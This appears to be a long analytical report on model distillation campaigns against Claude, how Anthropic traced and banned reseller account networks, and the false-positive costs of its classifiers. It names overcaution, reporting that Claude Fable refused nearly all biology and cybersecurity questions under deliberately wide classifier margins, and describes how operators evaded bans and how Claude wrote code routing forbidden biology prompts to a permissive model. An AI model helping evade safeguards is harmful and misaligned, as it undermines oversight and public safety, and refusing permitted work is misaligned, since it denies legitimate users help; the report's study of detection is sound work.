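The three labs in the February disclosure bought their access through resellers, whose networks Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". Each network spreads its traffic over many accounts, some with Anthropic and some with cloud companies that also sell Claude. One network had more than 20,000 accounts. Losing a single account matters little, and the operator replaces each one that Anthropic bans, so bans don't shrink the network.

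MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which shows how quickly a copier can adjust. It must have had software that routes requests among models, and that software could presumably also route them away from a banned account. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies use software that automatically switches to another route to a model when a provider blocks one.

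The best-documented return after a ban involved biology rather than distillation. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform for virologists and worked with partners to take down its relays. The operator, which presumably had a tiny fraction of Alibaba's budget, was back within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers still reached Claude through services that promise not to store prompts.

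How much a ban costs the operator depends heavily on how soon it comes. 许 reports that Anthropic closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. Alibaba's accounts in the spring averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, so if an account cost $20 to set up (an invented figure), that would have added less than two cents to each exchange. An account that lasted two hours would have sent only about 70 exchanges, even at the campaign's peak pace, and the set-up cost would have been 28 cents per exchange. Anthropic's total of tens of thousands of banned accounts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long they lasted.

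### How Anthropic traced the campaigns

Noticing a campaign and working out who runs it are separate jobs. Anthropic could see 500 accounts collecting programming exercises without knowing whether the collector was MiniMax or a start-up in Texas. Its published explanations are mostly about the second job:

| Who | What helped Anthropic identify them | How hard it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Request metadata that led to particular researchers | Fairly easy |
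| Moonshot | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles | Fairly easy |
| MiniMax | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans | Moderately hard |
| Reseller's relay used for research on poxviruses | Logins through proxies shared with a banned account farm | Moderately hard |
| Platform for virologists | A grant application that the biology classifier blocked | Very hard |

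The last column is a rough judgement because Anthropic doesn't publish the details. Detection is hardest to avoid in the virologists' case because the user wanted help with the text that revealed the platform.

Moonshot used several kinds of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Someone there had evidently thought about detection, but the requests still carried details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

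The metadata may explain only how Anthropic learned the labs' names. Critics can fairly say that a lab with cleaner metadata would not be on Anthropic's list, but Anthropic might still have banned its accounts for their volume and coordination, without knowing who ran them. The September report would omit such cases because it covers campaigns that Anthropic attributed to specific labs with high confidence. The published cases therefore probably make copiers look more careless than they are.

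Technically skilled abusers are also less careful about hiding than one might expect. The same report describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. This person used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, then left a server's address and several of their own credentials exposed.

OpenAI's attribution is harder to assess. It linked a core cluster of the activity it disrupted in September to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot make the claim plausible, but they don't show whether OpenAI relied on a careless mistake or on traces that a better-disguised lab would also have left.

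### The campaigns nobody caught

Anthropic has publicly accused seven Chinese labs of distillation, but that number doesn't show how many others, if any, escaped detection. A longer list wouldn't show whether Anthropic was catching a larger share, because the number of caught campaigns can rise when detection improves or when more labs copy.

There are signs that Anthropic missed some campaigns or found them late. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse StepFun of copying from four Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026, but StepFun appears in neither the February nor the September disclosure. The agencies also date some of Alibaba's copying to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's June letter began. But Anthropic may have known about both without disclosing them, and the agencies were careless with dates elsewhere in their advisory. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September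 may have run for as long as twelve weeks.

Where a provider looks also affects what it finds. Anthropic's "preserved thinking" restriction stops API customers from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, a common step in extracting Claude's reasoning. It covers every API account on the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on most of the affected models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees "the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse" there. New accounts are probably riskier, since operators keep opening them to replace banned ones. But a copier who had patiently used an old account for two years would be harder to spot, which would also make abuse look rarer among old accounts.

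Two AI companies could estimate how many campaigns they both missed by comparing their lists, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the next catch has marks, the lake holds about 400 fish. Similarly, if one company knew of 20 campaigns, the other knew of 15, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five campaigns would have escaped both. The method assumes that each company finds campaigns independently, which is doubtful because they share leads, and a copier who hides well from one probably hides well from the other. Both problems make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, but the estimate would still be useful as a minimum.

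A provider could better estimate how often capable abusers escape by hiring skilled outsiders to run practice campaigns without warning its detection team, then counting how many the team found. OpenAI did something like this to test its safeguards against reasoning extraction, but no provider appears to have published a similar test of how well it finds account networks.

Providers can also look for signs of copying in the finished model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) mentions statistical watermarks, which are faint patterns in a model's answers that can help a provider recognise another model trained on those answers. In principle, watermarks could expose a copier whose accounts had never looked suspicious, though the copier might try to remove them.

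Anthropic says its October defences have not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt. The early fall in harvested data is evidence about the copiers it has faced so far, who had been working against the previous defences and had little time to adapt to the new ones.

### Where banned copiers go

Someone banned for copying a model may stop, or may switch to another account, model or company. Anthropic says Alibaba shifted to its second pool of accounts, and Zhipu switched from Claude Fable to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model.

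Before the ban in May, the developers of the virologists' platform had already programmed it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, according to Anthropic, they added a test that failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described the work as a fix for excessive refusals.

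Anthropic wants other companies to build similar defences, since otherwise copiers will turn to less protected models. It also has a commercial reason, because a competitor with weaker defences can collect the revenue that Anthropic gives up. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and that the company thinks the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

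A move to another model can still leave the user worse off. Anthropic found a bird-flu researcher in an unsupported country who had done all their work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two models in its weakest class. Anthropic's stronger safeguards block this kind of research on its better models. The researcher kept going with much less useful help, which Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. A distiller who has to learn from last year's model is also worse off. But blocking loses most of its benefit if the distiller can switch to a rival's equally strong model, as Zhipu seems to have done.

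Nobody has published figures for copying across all providers before and after a wave of bans. The figures for Claude alone don't suggest that public exposure deterred anyone. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's copying both grew after the February disclosure, with Moonshot's reaching more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. The fall that Anthropic announced in October also covers only Claude, and some of the missing traffic may have moved to OpenAI or Google. The American agencies advise AI companies, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare what they see. If the companies did so and published the totals, outsiders could tell whether copying had fallen or only moved.

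### Evasion in theory

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models evasion as a game with two moves. Someone publishes a rule for classifying people, and each person then decides whether to change the features the rule uses. Changing features *x* to *y* has a cost *c(x, y)*, and a person makes the change if a favourable decision is worth more than that. A sensible rule-maker anticipates this and chooses the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has adjusted.

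Imagine a provider that gives each new account a trust score and accepts scores of 50 or more. A copier starts with a score of 40, values an account at $100 and can raise its score for $5 a point. It will pay for up to 20 points, which could bring its score to 60, so it can get in. The provider would have to require at least 61 to keep it out.

The higher threshold also affects honest people. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define the social burden of a rule as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. They prove that, in their model, making a rule more accurate by accounting for strategic behaviour also raises this burden. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, using American credit scores as a case study.

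In the example, an honest student with a score of 51 used to get in for free but now has to spend $50. If access is worth only $30 to the student, they give up. The original copier also gives up, because it would have to spend $105 on an account worth $100. But a richer copier that values the account at $200 pays the $105 and stays. The stricter threshold therefore removes the student and the poorer copier but not the richer one, as we would expect from Thereallo's argument.

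The example leaves out the number of accounts. The student pays once, while a copier with 25,000 accounts would have to pay $105 for each, or about $2.6 million. A check helps honest users most when its cost rises with every extra account, as it does with phone numbers and identity documents. A check on the client software works much less well, because the copier can work out how to pass it once and reuse the method on every account. On this reasoning, identity checks are a better tool against large networks than anything like Claude Code's hidden mark, even if honest users dislike showing a passport.

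Prompts are a less secure basis for detection than they seem. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) studied defences that analyse only a customer's queries. A good defence should let honest customers use the model freely and stop copiers from reconstructing it. Karchmer proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence of this type can do both for a certain class of simple models.

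The proof relies on an idea similar to encryption, which makes a message look random to anyone without the key. The copier uses a secret to choose queries that look like an honest customer's to any efficient observer, then uses the same secret to interpret the answers. An observer who could reliably tell the copier from an honest customer could also solve learning parity with noise, the problem of recovering a hidden rule from data containing errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is very hard, but nobody has proved it.

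Several of Karchmer's assumptions don't hold for Claude. The theorem covers models simple enough to represent as a reasonably small decision tree (a branching series of simple questions), and a large language model is far more complicated. The copier also needs to know what honest queries look like statistically to imitate them. Most importantly, the defence in the theorem uses only queries, while Anthropic also sees payments, network addresses and links between accounts.

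Moonshot used a cruder version of the same disguise, without cryptography. It forwarded its customers' real requests to Claude, and Anthropic still found the accounts. Karchmer's result is a good reason not to rely on prompts alone, but it doesn't show that cross-account detection must fail.

### Defences against a copier who adapts

Researchers have directly tested whether abusers can adapt to defences that alter a model's answers to make them less useful for training. The most studied of these, antidistillation sampling, changes the model's choice of words in a way that should make a copy trained on its answers perform worse, while keeping most of the answers correct.

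*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest in terms similar to Hardt's. The provider chooses how to alter its answers, within a limit on how far they may depart from the original model's. The copier then chooses which answers to learn from most. The provider tries to make the copier's best possible result as bad as it can.

To see how much the copier's choice matters, Allouah and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on the same altered answers. The passive version learned from all of them equally, while the adaptive one concentrated on those that helped it most. They tested antidistillation sampling and a cheaper defence of their own, called Product-of-Experts, on two sets of mathematics problems. The figures are the copy's accuracy:

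| Problems and defence | No defence | Defence, passive copier | Defence, adaptive copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 57 percent | 34 percent | 52 percent |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 57 percent | 39 percent | 49 percent |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 15 percent | 9 percent | 13 percent |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 15 percent | 9 percent | 13 percent |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered an adaptive copier's accuracy by only 5 points, although the loss had seemed to be 23. The defence also lowered the original model's accuracy from 87 to 82 percent, so honest users lost about as much as the adaptive copier did. The tradeoff was better on the harder MATH problems, where the original model lost less than a point and the adaptive copier lost about two. Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound, because their copier only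 chose among answers it already had and asked no further questions.

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against copiers with different resources and found that its effectiveness depends on how many requests the copier can make, how many different questions it has, and what the provider's interface allows. In the original test, a copier that asked each question once lost around 40 percent of its accuracy at a setting that reduced the accuracy of the provider's model by about 20 percent. A copier that could make twice as many requests as it had questions recovered almost completely from the defence's milder settings.

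At stronger settings, Libon and colleagues gave the copier only as many requests as an honest user would need to get correct answers from the weakened model, which was enough for a nearly complete recovery. A provider therefore can't easily prevent this with a usage limit, because honest customers also have to ask again when an answer is bad.

These results make account detection more important. A copier with a network of accounts can make far more requests than one customer, so altered answers offer little protection unless the provider also finds the network. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) adds that some defences that look effective right after distillation stop working once the copier trains its model further.

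Altered answers may also do the most harm to users who are wrongly suspected. The American agencies that recommend altering answers say in the same advisory that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the data they collect and detecting countermeasures. A wrongly suspected graduate student is unlikely to have anything similar, and may train on the bad data or publish results from it. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so their exact figures won't carry over to Claude or GPT, but the student would probably still be at a disadvantage.

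### What happened with web bots

Websites have tried for decades to tell people from bots, and independent researchers have measured how well they do it. In *Web Runner 2049*, Azad, Starov and colleagues (2020) studied services that websites pay to block bots. They analysed the code these services place on customers' pages and visited protected sites with bots built from well-known tools and popular browsers. More than 75 percent of the sites stopped basic bots, but bots that looked more like ordinary visitors got past up to 82 percent of them.

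Evidence of this kind on adverse selection is missing for AI providers. Suppose 100 basic bots and 100 of the most successful ones each visit a randomly chosen site from the study. The sites would block at least 75 of the basic bots but perhaps only 18 of the better ones, so about four-fifths of the blocked bots would be basic. A company that looked only at its blocked traffic would conclude that most bots are basic, although only half are.

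CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human, have done even worse. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 of them and compared the results with bots that other researchers had described:

| Puzzle | People: time | People: accuracy | Bots: time | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9 to 15 seconds | 50 to 84 percent | under 1 second | 99.8 percent |
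| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3 to 5 seconds | 71 to 85 percent | 1.4 seconds | 100 percent |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15 to 26 seconds | 81 percent | 17.5 seconds | 85 percent |
| hCaptcha images | 18 to 32 seconds | 71 to 81 percent | 14.9 seconds | 98 percent |

The bots were more accurate than people on all four and clearly faster on three. The comparison is imperfect because the bot figures come from separate studies, some older than the puzzles in use by 2023. Even so, a website that turned away everyone who failed a distorted-text puzzle would mostly have turned away people. By then the puzzle tested patience and eyesight, and professional bot operators could pass it with software.

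Resellers already pay people to complete identity checks, the closest thing AI providers have to a CAPTCHA. But an AI provider can also watch an account for weeks, see how its owner pays and compare it with every other account, while a website usually has to judge an anonymous visitor within seconds. A bot can harm a website in a single visit, by buying concert tickets or copying a page, but a distiller gains almost nothing from one successful request because useful training data takes sustained volume.

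Abusers who need volume give the provider many chances to notice them. If each account had a 1 in 10,000 chance per active day of making a slip that exposed the whole network, Alibaba's spring campaign, with about 25,000 accounts over 45 days, would have made more than 100 such slips. A single bot visit with the same risk would almost certainly succeed.

A smaller copier might want a million exchanges, which Lambert says is about the usual size of a dataset. At Alibaba's average of 26 exchanges per account per day, that takes about 38,000 days of account use, whether spread over many accounts or many months. The chance of finishing without a slip is about 2 percent. If the daily risk is 1 in 100,000 instead, the chance rises to 68 percent, while Alibaba would still be almost certain to slip. The copier could need far fewer days of account use if it sent more requests through each account,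 but the higher volume might expose it.

Real slips are less independent than this assumes. One bad software setting can expose every account on the same day, and an operator who keeps accounts in separate groups loses fewer at a time. Nobody outside the companies knows the true daily risk. But with either of these figures, a campaign as large as Alibaba's has almost no chance of staying hidden, whatever its budget, while a patient copier that needs only a million exchanges may well escape.

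## How many innocent users does a low error rate flag?

A provider can act on weaker evidence to catch people who copy its model patiently, but it will then flag more innocent users. Anthropic says its classifier against reasoning extraction has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, but whether most flags are correct depends mainly on how common extraction is.

### From error rate to precision

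Call the base rate b, the detection rate (the share of extraction attempts that the classifier catches) d, and the false-positive rate f. Out of N requests, bN are extraction attempts, and the classifier catches dbN of them. The other (1 − b)N requests are innocent, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

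Suppose a provider receives a billion requests, and its classifier catches 90 percent of extraction attempts with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The false-positive rate is Anthropic's ceiling, and the other figures are invented.

| Extraction attempts | Attempts caught | Innocent requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 10,000 | 90,000 | 999,900 | 8 percent |
| 1 request in 900 | 1,000,000 | 998,889 | 50 percent |
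| 1 request in 100 | 9,000,000 | 990,000 | 90 percent |

The classifier flags about a million innocent requests in every row. Its flags go from nearly always wrong to nearly always right only because the number of guilty requests changes.

The detection rate divided by the false-positive rate is 900, so a flag makes a request's odds of being an extraction attempt 900 times higher. If the odds start at 1 to 900, a flag makes them even. If extraction is rarer than that, most flags are mistakes.

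If 1 request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, catching every attempt would raise the classifier's precision only from 8 percent to 9 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent instead would raise it to 47 percent. Anthropic's actual false-positive rate may be well below its ceiling, so precision may be much higher than 8 percent.

Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each affecting ten records. Only 1 record in 50,000 relates to a break-in. Even if a detector caught every break-in, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real if it wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 innocent records. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, the same rate as Anthropic's ceiling,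 about 2 percent would be real.

Axelsson thought that security officers would stop responding to alarms if 49 out of every 50 were false. The organisation would then have to fix the detector or give it up. When a classifier blocks requests automatically, 49 out of every 50 blocks can keep being wrong without tiring anyone at the company, because the users deal with the mistakes.

### What the base rate might be

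Outsiders don't know the base rate for Claude. The company has published counts of known copying, but calculating a base rate also requires the total number of requests. Anthropic's figures for four labs between May and July come to about 190 million exchanges, or roughly 2 million a day. If that were 1 in 100 requests, Claude would receive about 200 million requests a day. If it were 1 in 10,000, Claude would receive about 20 billion, which seems high even though a coding tool can send a hundred requests in an afternoon. The break-even point corresponds to a little under 2 billion requests a day.

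These figures could be too low, because they leave out any campaigns that Anthropic missed. They could also be too high, because they include exchanges that never asked for Claude's reasoning, such as the ordinary customer requests that Moonshot forwarded. The classifier against reasoning extraction isn't designed to detect those.

The base rate also falls when a defence works. If copiers give up on extracting reasoning, the classifier will still flag the same number of innocent requests, but few extraction attempts will be left to catch, so its precision will fall sharply. The fall in harvested data that Anthropic announced in October could mean that distillers make fewer attempts or that they get less from each one. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard is bad, though innocent users are still blocked.

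Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing the share of all requests that the classifier flags. Under its own ceiling, wrongly flagged requests can make up at most 0.1 percent of all requests. If the classifier flags 1 percent of requests, at least nine flags in ten are correct. If it flags 0.11 percent, as few as about one in eleven may be correct. Neither calculation requires the base rate or the detection rate. The published share would probably be of little use to a copier, since it doesn't show which prompts get through.

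### A low average can hide a high rate

An overall false-positive rate says very little about a small group, such as the researchers whom critics worry about. Suppose that researchers send 1 percent of the innocent requests in the example and that the classifier flags 5 percent of theirs, compared with 0.04 percent of everyone else's:

| Group | Innocent requests | Share flagged | Number flagged |
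|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 million | 5 percent | 500,000 |
| Everyone else | 990 million | 0.04 percent | 396,000 |
| Total | 1 billion | 0.09 percent | 896,000 |

Mistakes on researchers' requests add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the provider can truthfully report a rate below 0.1 percent. Yet the classifier flags researchers' requests 125 times as often as other users' requests, and researchers' requests account for more than half of its mistakes. If a group sent 1 in every 1,000 innocent requests, the provider could in principle block all of that group's requests and still keep the overall rate from exceeding 0.1 percent.

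Penalising accounts only after repeated blocks widens the gap. A developer who sends 1,000 requests a month would be blocked about once every two or three months at the lower rate, while a researcher who sends as many would be blocked about 50 times a month. If Anthropic tightened an account's usage limits after ten blocks in a month, it would almost never restrict the ordinary developer, whose blocks are bad luck, but it would restrict virtually every researcher in the example, because their normal work sets off the classifier.

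Testing the critics' claim would require the false-positive rate among researchers or among people who use gateways, which no provider appears to publish. Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests in the categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives", but a small group would produce a low volume even if its false-positive rate were high.

Anthropic could probably measure the rate easily. It could take accounts whose owners it has verified as university researchers, find the requests that the classifier blocked, and have people check them against the rest of each account's activity. An academic discount would not be enough to verify an owner, since fraudsters exploit those discounts too. The critics' case against this classifier would be greatly weakened if the rate were near 0.1 percent and largely confirmed if it were near 5 percent.

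Anthropic would also have to choose what to count. After the API switches a blocked request to a second model, it sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. If the first of 50 requests in a conversation is wrongly blocked, a count of blocked requests will show one mistake, although the developer may have got a weaker model's answer 50 times. This doesn't apply to blocks on reasoning extraction, because Anthropic doesn't recommend a second model for those, but it could affect engineers whose requests are blocked under the restriction on developing frontier models.

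### What happened to biologists

Outside testers have measured something like a subgroup rate for Claude Fable 5, but for biology and cybersecurity rather than distillation. By Anthropic's early count, more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never switched to another model. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators put the refusal rate at about 35 percent.

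Vals AI's scores show how easily an average can hide this. The safeguards barely changed Fable's overall score, which was 75.14 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused and 74.92 percent when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered Fable's score from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent and its rank from second to 94th.

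Anthropic had chosen this result, at least in broad terms. When it redeployed Fable 5 after withdrawing it, Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its safety classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It had made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A high error rate in one field can therefore be a company's choice, which the company can change. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests.

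That figure is also an average. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement on everyday questions, such as what lab results or symptoms mean. If most biology questions come from patients and students, the average could fall by 85 percent while a virologist notices little change.

The biology figures are a reason not to assume that a low overall rate means a low rate for every group. They don't prove that the distillation classifier treats AI researchers the way Fable treated biologists. Anthropic had a strong reason to accept false alarms about biological weapons, and may well have set a narrower margin for distillation.

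### A detector that outsiders can check

Providers don't publish their detectors or the traffic they test them on, but some academics do. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) comes with code for a method that assesses prompts in batches of 1,500, called windows, rather than individually. A window can come from one account, a group of accounts or all the traffic in a short period.

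The method starts by turning each prompt into a list of numbers, chosen so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the new window with batches of past traffic that the provider believes to be innocent. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which combines three averages:

MMD² = similarity within the new window + similarity within the past batch − 2 × similarity between the two

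Similarity here is a score that is close to 1 for two prompts with nearly the same meaning and falls towards 0 as their meanings diverge. Suppose that two prompts from past traffic have an average similarity of 0.30. If the new window is ordinary traffic, all three averages will be about 0.30, and the result will be 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If the window is full of variations on one medical question, its prompts might have an average similarity of 0.50 with one another and 0.32 with past traffic. The result is then 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is a sign that the window came from somewhere else. (These similarities are invented.)

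Liu and colleagues set the threshold for a suspicious result by comparing innocent batches with one another 1,000 times and choosing the value that 95 percent of the results fell below. This method needs no examples of copying, so a provider can use it without knowing what the next campaign will look like. The detector flagged far fewer than the 5 percent of innocent windows that this threshold would suggest, probably because it averages each new window's score over 20 past batches, which removes much of the random variation.

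They tested the detector on 14 pairings of copying prompts with innocent ones, using four published methods of copying a model, and compared it with six older methods. Here are the results for three of the seven, with the share of windows that each flagged:

| Method | No copying | 5 percent copying | 10 percent copying | All copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 percent | 59.0 percent | 93.7 percent | 100 percent |
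| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 percent | 70.5 percent | 83.2 percent | 100 percent |
| PRADA, adapted for text | 7.3 percent | 18.9 percent | 25.4 percent | 77.8 percent |

The MMD detector also caught every window in which a quarter or half of the prompts came from a copier, and its average detection rate across the five levels of copying was 90.5 percent. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far each prompt lies from the centre of normal traffic, was better at detecting copying when only a very small share of the prompts came from a copier, but it wrongly flagged about one innocent window in seven.

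Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published PRADA, the oldest of the three, in 2019 to protect image classifiers, and reported that it caught every known attack without a false positive. It relied on the distances between a customer's queries, which tend to follow a bell curve for honest customers. When Liu and colleagues applied the original version to text, it flagged 51.6 percent of innocent users and 49.0 percent of copiers, which is about as good as chance. A detector's false-positive rate on one kind of traffic can be worthless for predicting its rate on another.

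### Who counted as innocent

The innocent traffic in these tests came from public text collections, including IMDB film reviews, news articles, reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD, and medical questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. None of these collections was meant to represent researchers at work or developers with unusual set-ups, though WildChat may contain a few.

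The test's design made false alarms even less likely. Liu and colleagues split each innocent collection in two, using 80 percent as past traffic and taking the innocent test windows from the other 20 percent. The detector was therefore comparing film reviews, for example, with other film reviews. The test included no new users whose honest work looked different from all the past traffic, which is the case critics care about.

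A researcher who runs SQuAD through a model to measure its reading ability would send 1,500 prompts with the same structure. In some of the tests, SQuAD questions were the innocent traffic, but one of the four copying methods also used SQuAD-style prompts. If a provider compared the researcher's window with general traffic, the detector would very likely flag it, because the window would be unusual and the detector measures difference from normal traffic rather than copying.

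The 0.3 percent rate is based on only about six false alarms in 2,100 innocent windows (50 for each of the 14 pairings, repeated three times). The rate is also per window, so a customer's risk grows with each window checked. A customer who sends 1,500 requests a month fills 12 windows a year and would have about a 3.5 percent chance of at least one false alarm in that time, if the errors were independent. If 1 account in 1,000 belonged to a copier, checking every account once would produce about three false alarms for each correct one, even if the detector caught every copier.

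Smaller windows don't solve this, because with 100 prompts instead of 1,500, the detector found only 1.2 percent of the windows in which 5 percent of the traffic was copying. The accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a provider would have to link several accounts to fill a 1,500-prompt window. If a reseller ran those accounts, the window would also contain prompts from its other customers, and the detector flags the whole window without identifying which requests were copying.

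The past traffic also has to be free of copying. Liu and colleagues mixed copying prompts into it. When these made up 1 percent of the traffic, the detector wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of innocent windows, no more than it did with clean traffic in the same experiment. At 5 percent it flagged 62.7 percent of innocent windows, and at 10 percent it flagged 93.9 percent. Once copying is part of what counts as normal, traffic without it looks unusual. A provider that had missed a large campaign for months could build this error into its own detector, but only if copying made up several percent of the traffic it used.

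A real provider should do better in some ways, since it can also see payments, timing and links between accounts. Liu and colleagues present their method as a baseline, not a complete defence. Their results are still useful evidence that a simple statistical test can find bulk copying with few false alarms among ordinary users. The false-alarm rate among researchers is unknown, both for this method and for Anthropic's figure.

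### Card payments and social-media bots

Banks' fraud flags are often wrong, even though banks have screened card payments for decades and learn about many of their mistakes from customers who complain within minutes. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that only one in five payments that banks declare fraudulent really is, and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the previous year.

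These estimates fit a very low false-positive rate. In recent years the European Central Bank has put card fraud at around 0.03 percent of the value of card payments, so suppose that 1 payment in 3,000 is fraudulent and that banks catch 70 percent of the fraud. If only one flag in five is correct, banks must be flagging about 0.09 percent of honest payments, just under Anthropic's ceiling. Someone who pays by card 200 times a year would then have about a 17 percent chance, or roughly one in six, of at least one wrongful flag. The close match is partly luck, because the 70 percent and the 200 payments are assumptions. But the example is a realistic picture of a mature system with an error rate near 0.1 percent. Most payments go through, but most flags are wrong, and a fair number of honest customers are wrongly flagged every year.

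Wedge and colleagues also reduced false positives by building a model that compared each payment with the past behaviour of the same card. A payment in Lagos at three in the morning, for example, is odd for most European customers, but not for one who flies there every month. In a test on 1.85 million payments from a large bank, the model produced 54 percent fewer false positives than the bank's existing system.

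AI providers could similarly compare researchers' activity with their own past behavior. A laboratory that has graded other models' answers every Friday for a year is behaving normally by its own standards, even if its activity looks strange next to the average customer's. The method helps least with new accounts, which have no history. It would also help a copier who started slowly and built up an innocent-looking record avoid being flagged, so a provider could not rely on it alone.

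Detecting social-media bots is a closer comparison in one respect, because there too it is hard to find out afterwards whether a flag was right. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, examined Botometer, a tool that scores how much a Twitter account resembles a bot. So that they could check the scores, they used 4,134 accounts that they already knew to be human or automated, and they followed the scores for three months.

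The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German rather than English. They also changed over time, so the same account could be classified as human and later as a bot, even with a cautious threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser warned that many academic studies had probably unknowingly counted a large number of people as bots.

Both problems could affect distillation classifiers. A classifier trained mostly on English prompts might make more mistakes with Korean ones, and an overall error rate would hide this, just as it hides mistakes with researchers. Since providers keep adjusting their classifiers as copiers change tactics, an error rate measured in October may be out of date by December. Botometer is only an analogy, though, because it assessed accounts from public activity, while an AI provider sees every prompt and the payment details.

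### Blocked users can't prove their innocence

A bank can text a customer to ask whether a payment was genuine, and the answer is usually reliable. Asking wouldn't work for distillation, because someone copying a model would say the requests were for coursework, just as a student would. The provider has to infer what the user was doing, and blocking them often destroys the evidence.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in "The Selective Labels Problem" (2017). Their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. Its records therefore include mistaken releases but not needless detentions, and anyone who evaluates the system by those records will underestimate how often it jails people needlessly.

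Bans can also prevent the evidence that would show they were mistaken. If a provider closes a doctoral student's account in November, the student can't use that account to produce a paper the following spring that might have explained the strange prompts. Successful appeals reveal some mistakes, but they miss users who don't appeal or who fail to persuade the provider.

When a provider blocks one request and leaves the account open, it can watch what the user does next, but an honest developer and a copier will probably both reword the prompt and try again. A reviewer who sees three attempts to get a model's reasoning past a filter may mistake a developer trying to fix a broken application for a persistent copier.

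The provider could test its classifier on prompts that people have already labelled, without waiting for outcomes. But the labellers have to decide which prompts are innocent, often from the text alone. If a prompt asks the model to write out each step before answering, they can't tell from the text whether the answer will go into a training set or a homework assignment.

Lakkaraju and colleagues got around the problem by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so the defendants a lenient judge releases can stand in for similar ones a strict judge would have jailed. A provider could create the same kind of comparison by letting a small random sample of flagged requests through, recording which accounts sent them, and checking some weeks later whether those accounts had gone on to collect answers in bulk.

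This would do very little harm with single requests. In the example with a billion requests and 1 extraction attempt in 10,000, the classifier raises about 1.09 million flags. Letting through 1 in 1,000 of them would release about 1,090 answers. Only about 90 of those would go to copiers, who usually want about a million. The same experiment with bans would do much more harm. A provider that leaves a suspected account open for a month gives a real copier a month of access, and if the account belongs to a large network, the provider may have to leave the rest of the network open too.

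## Who is known to have been flagged by mistake?

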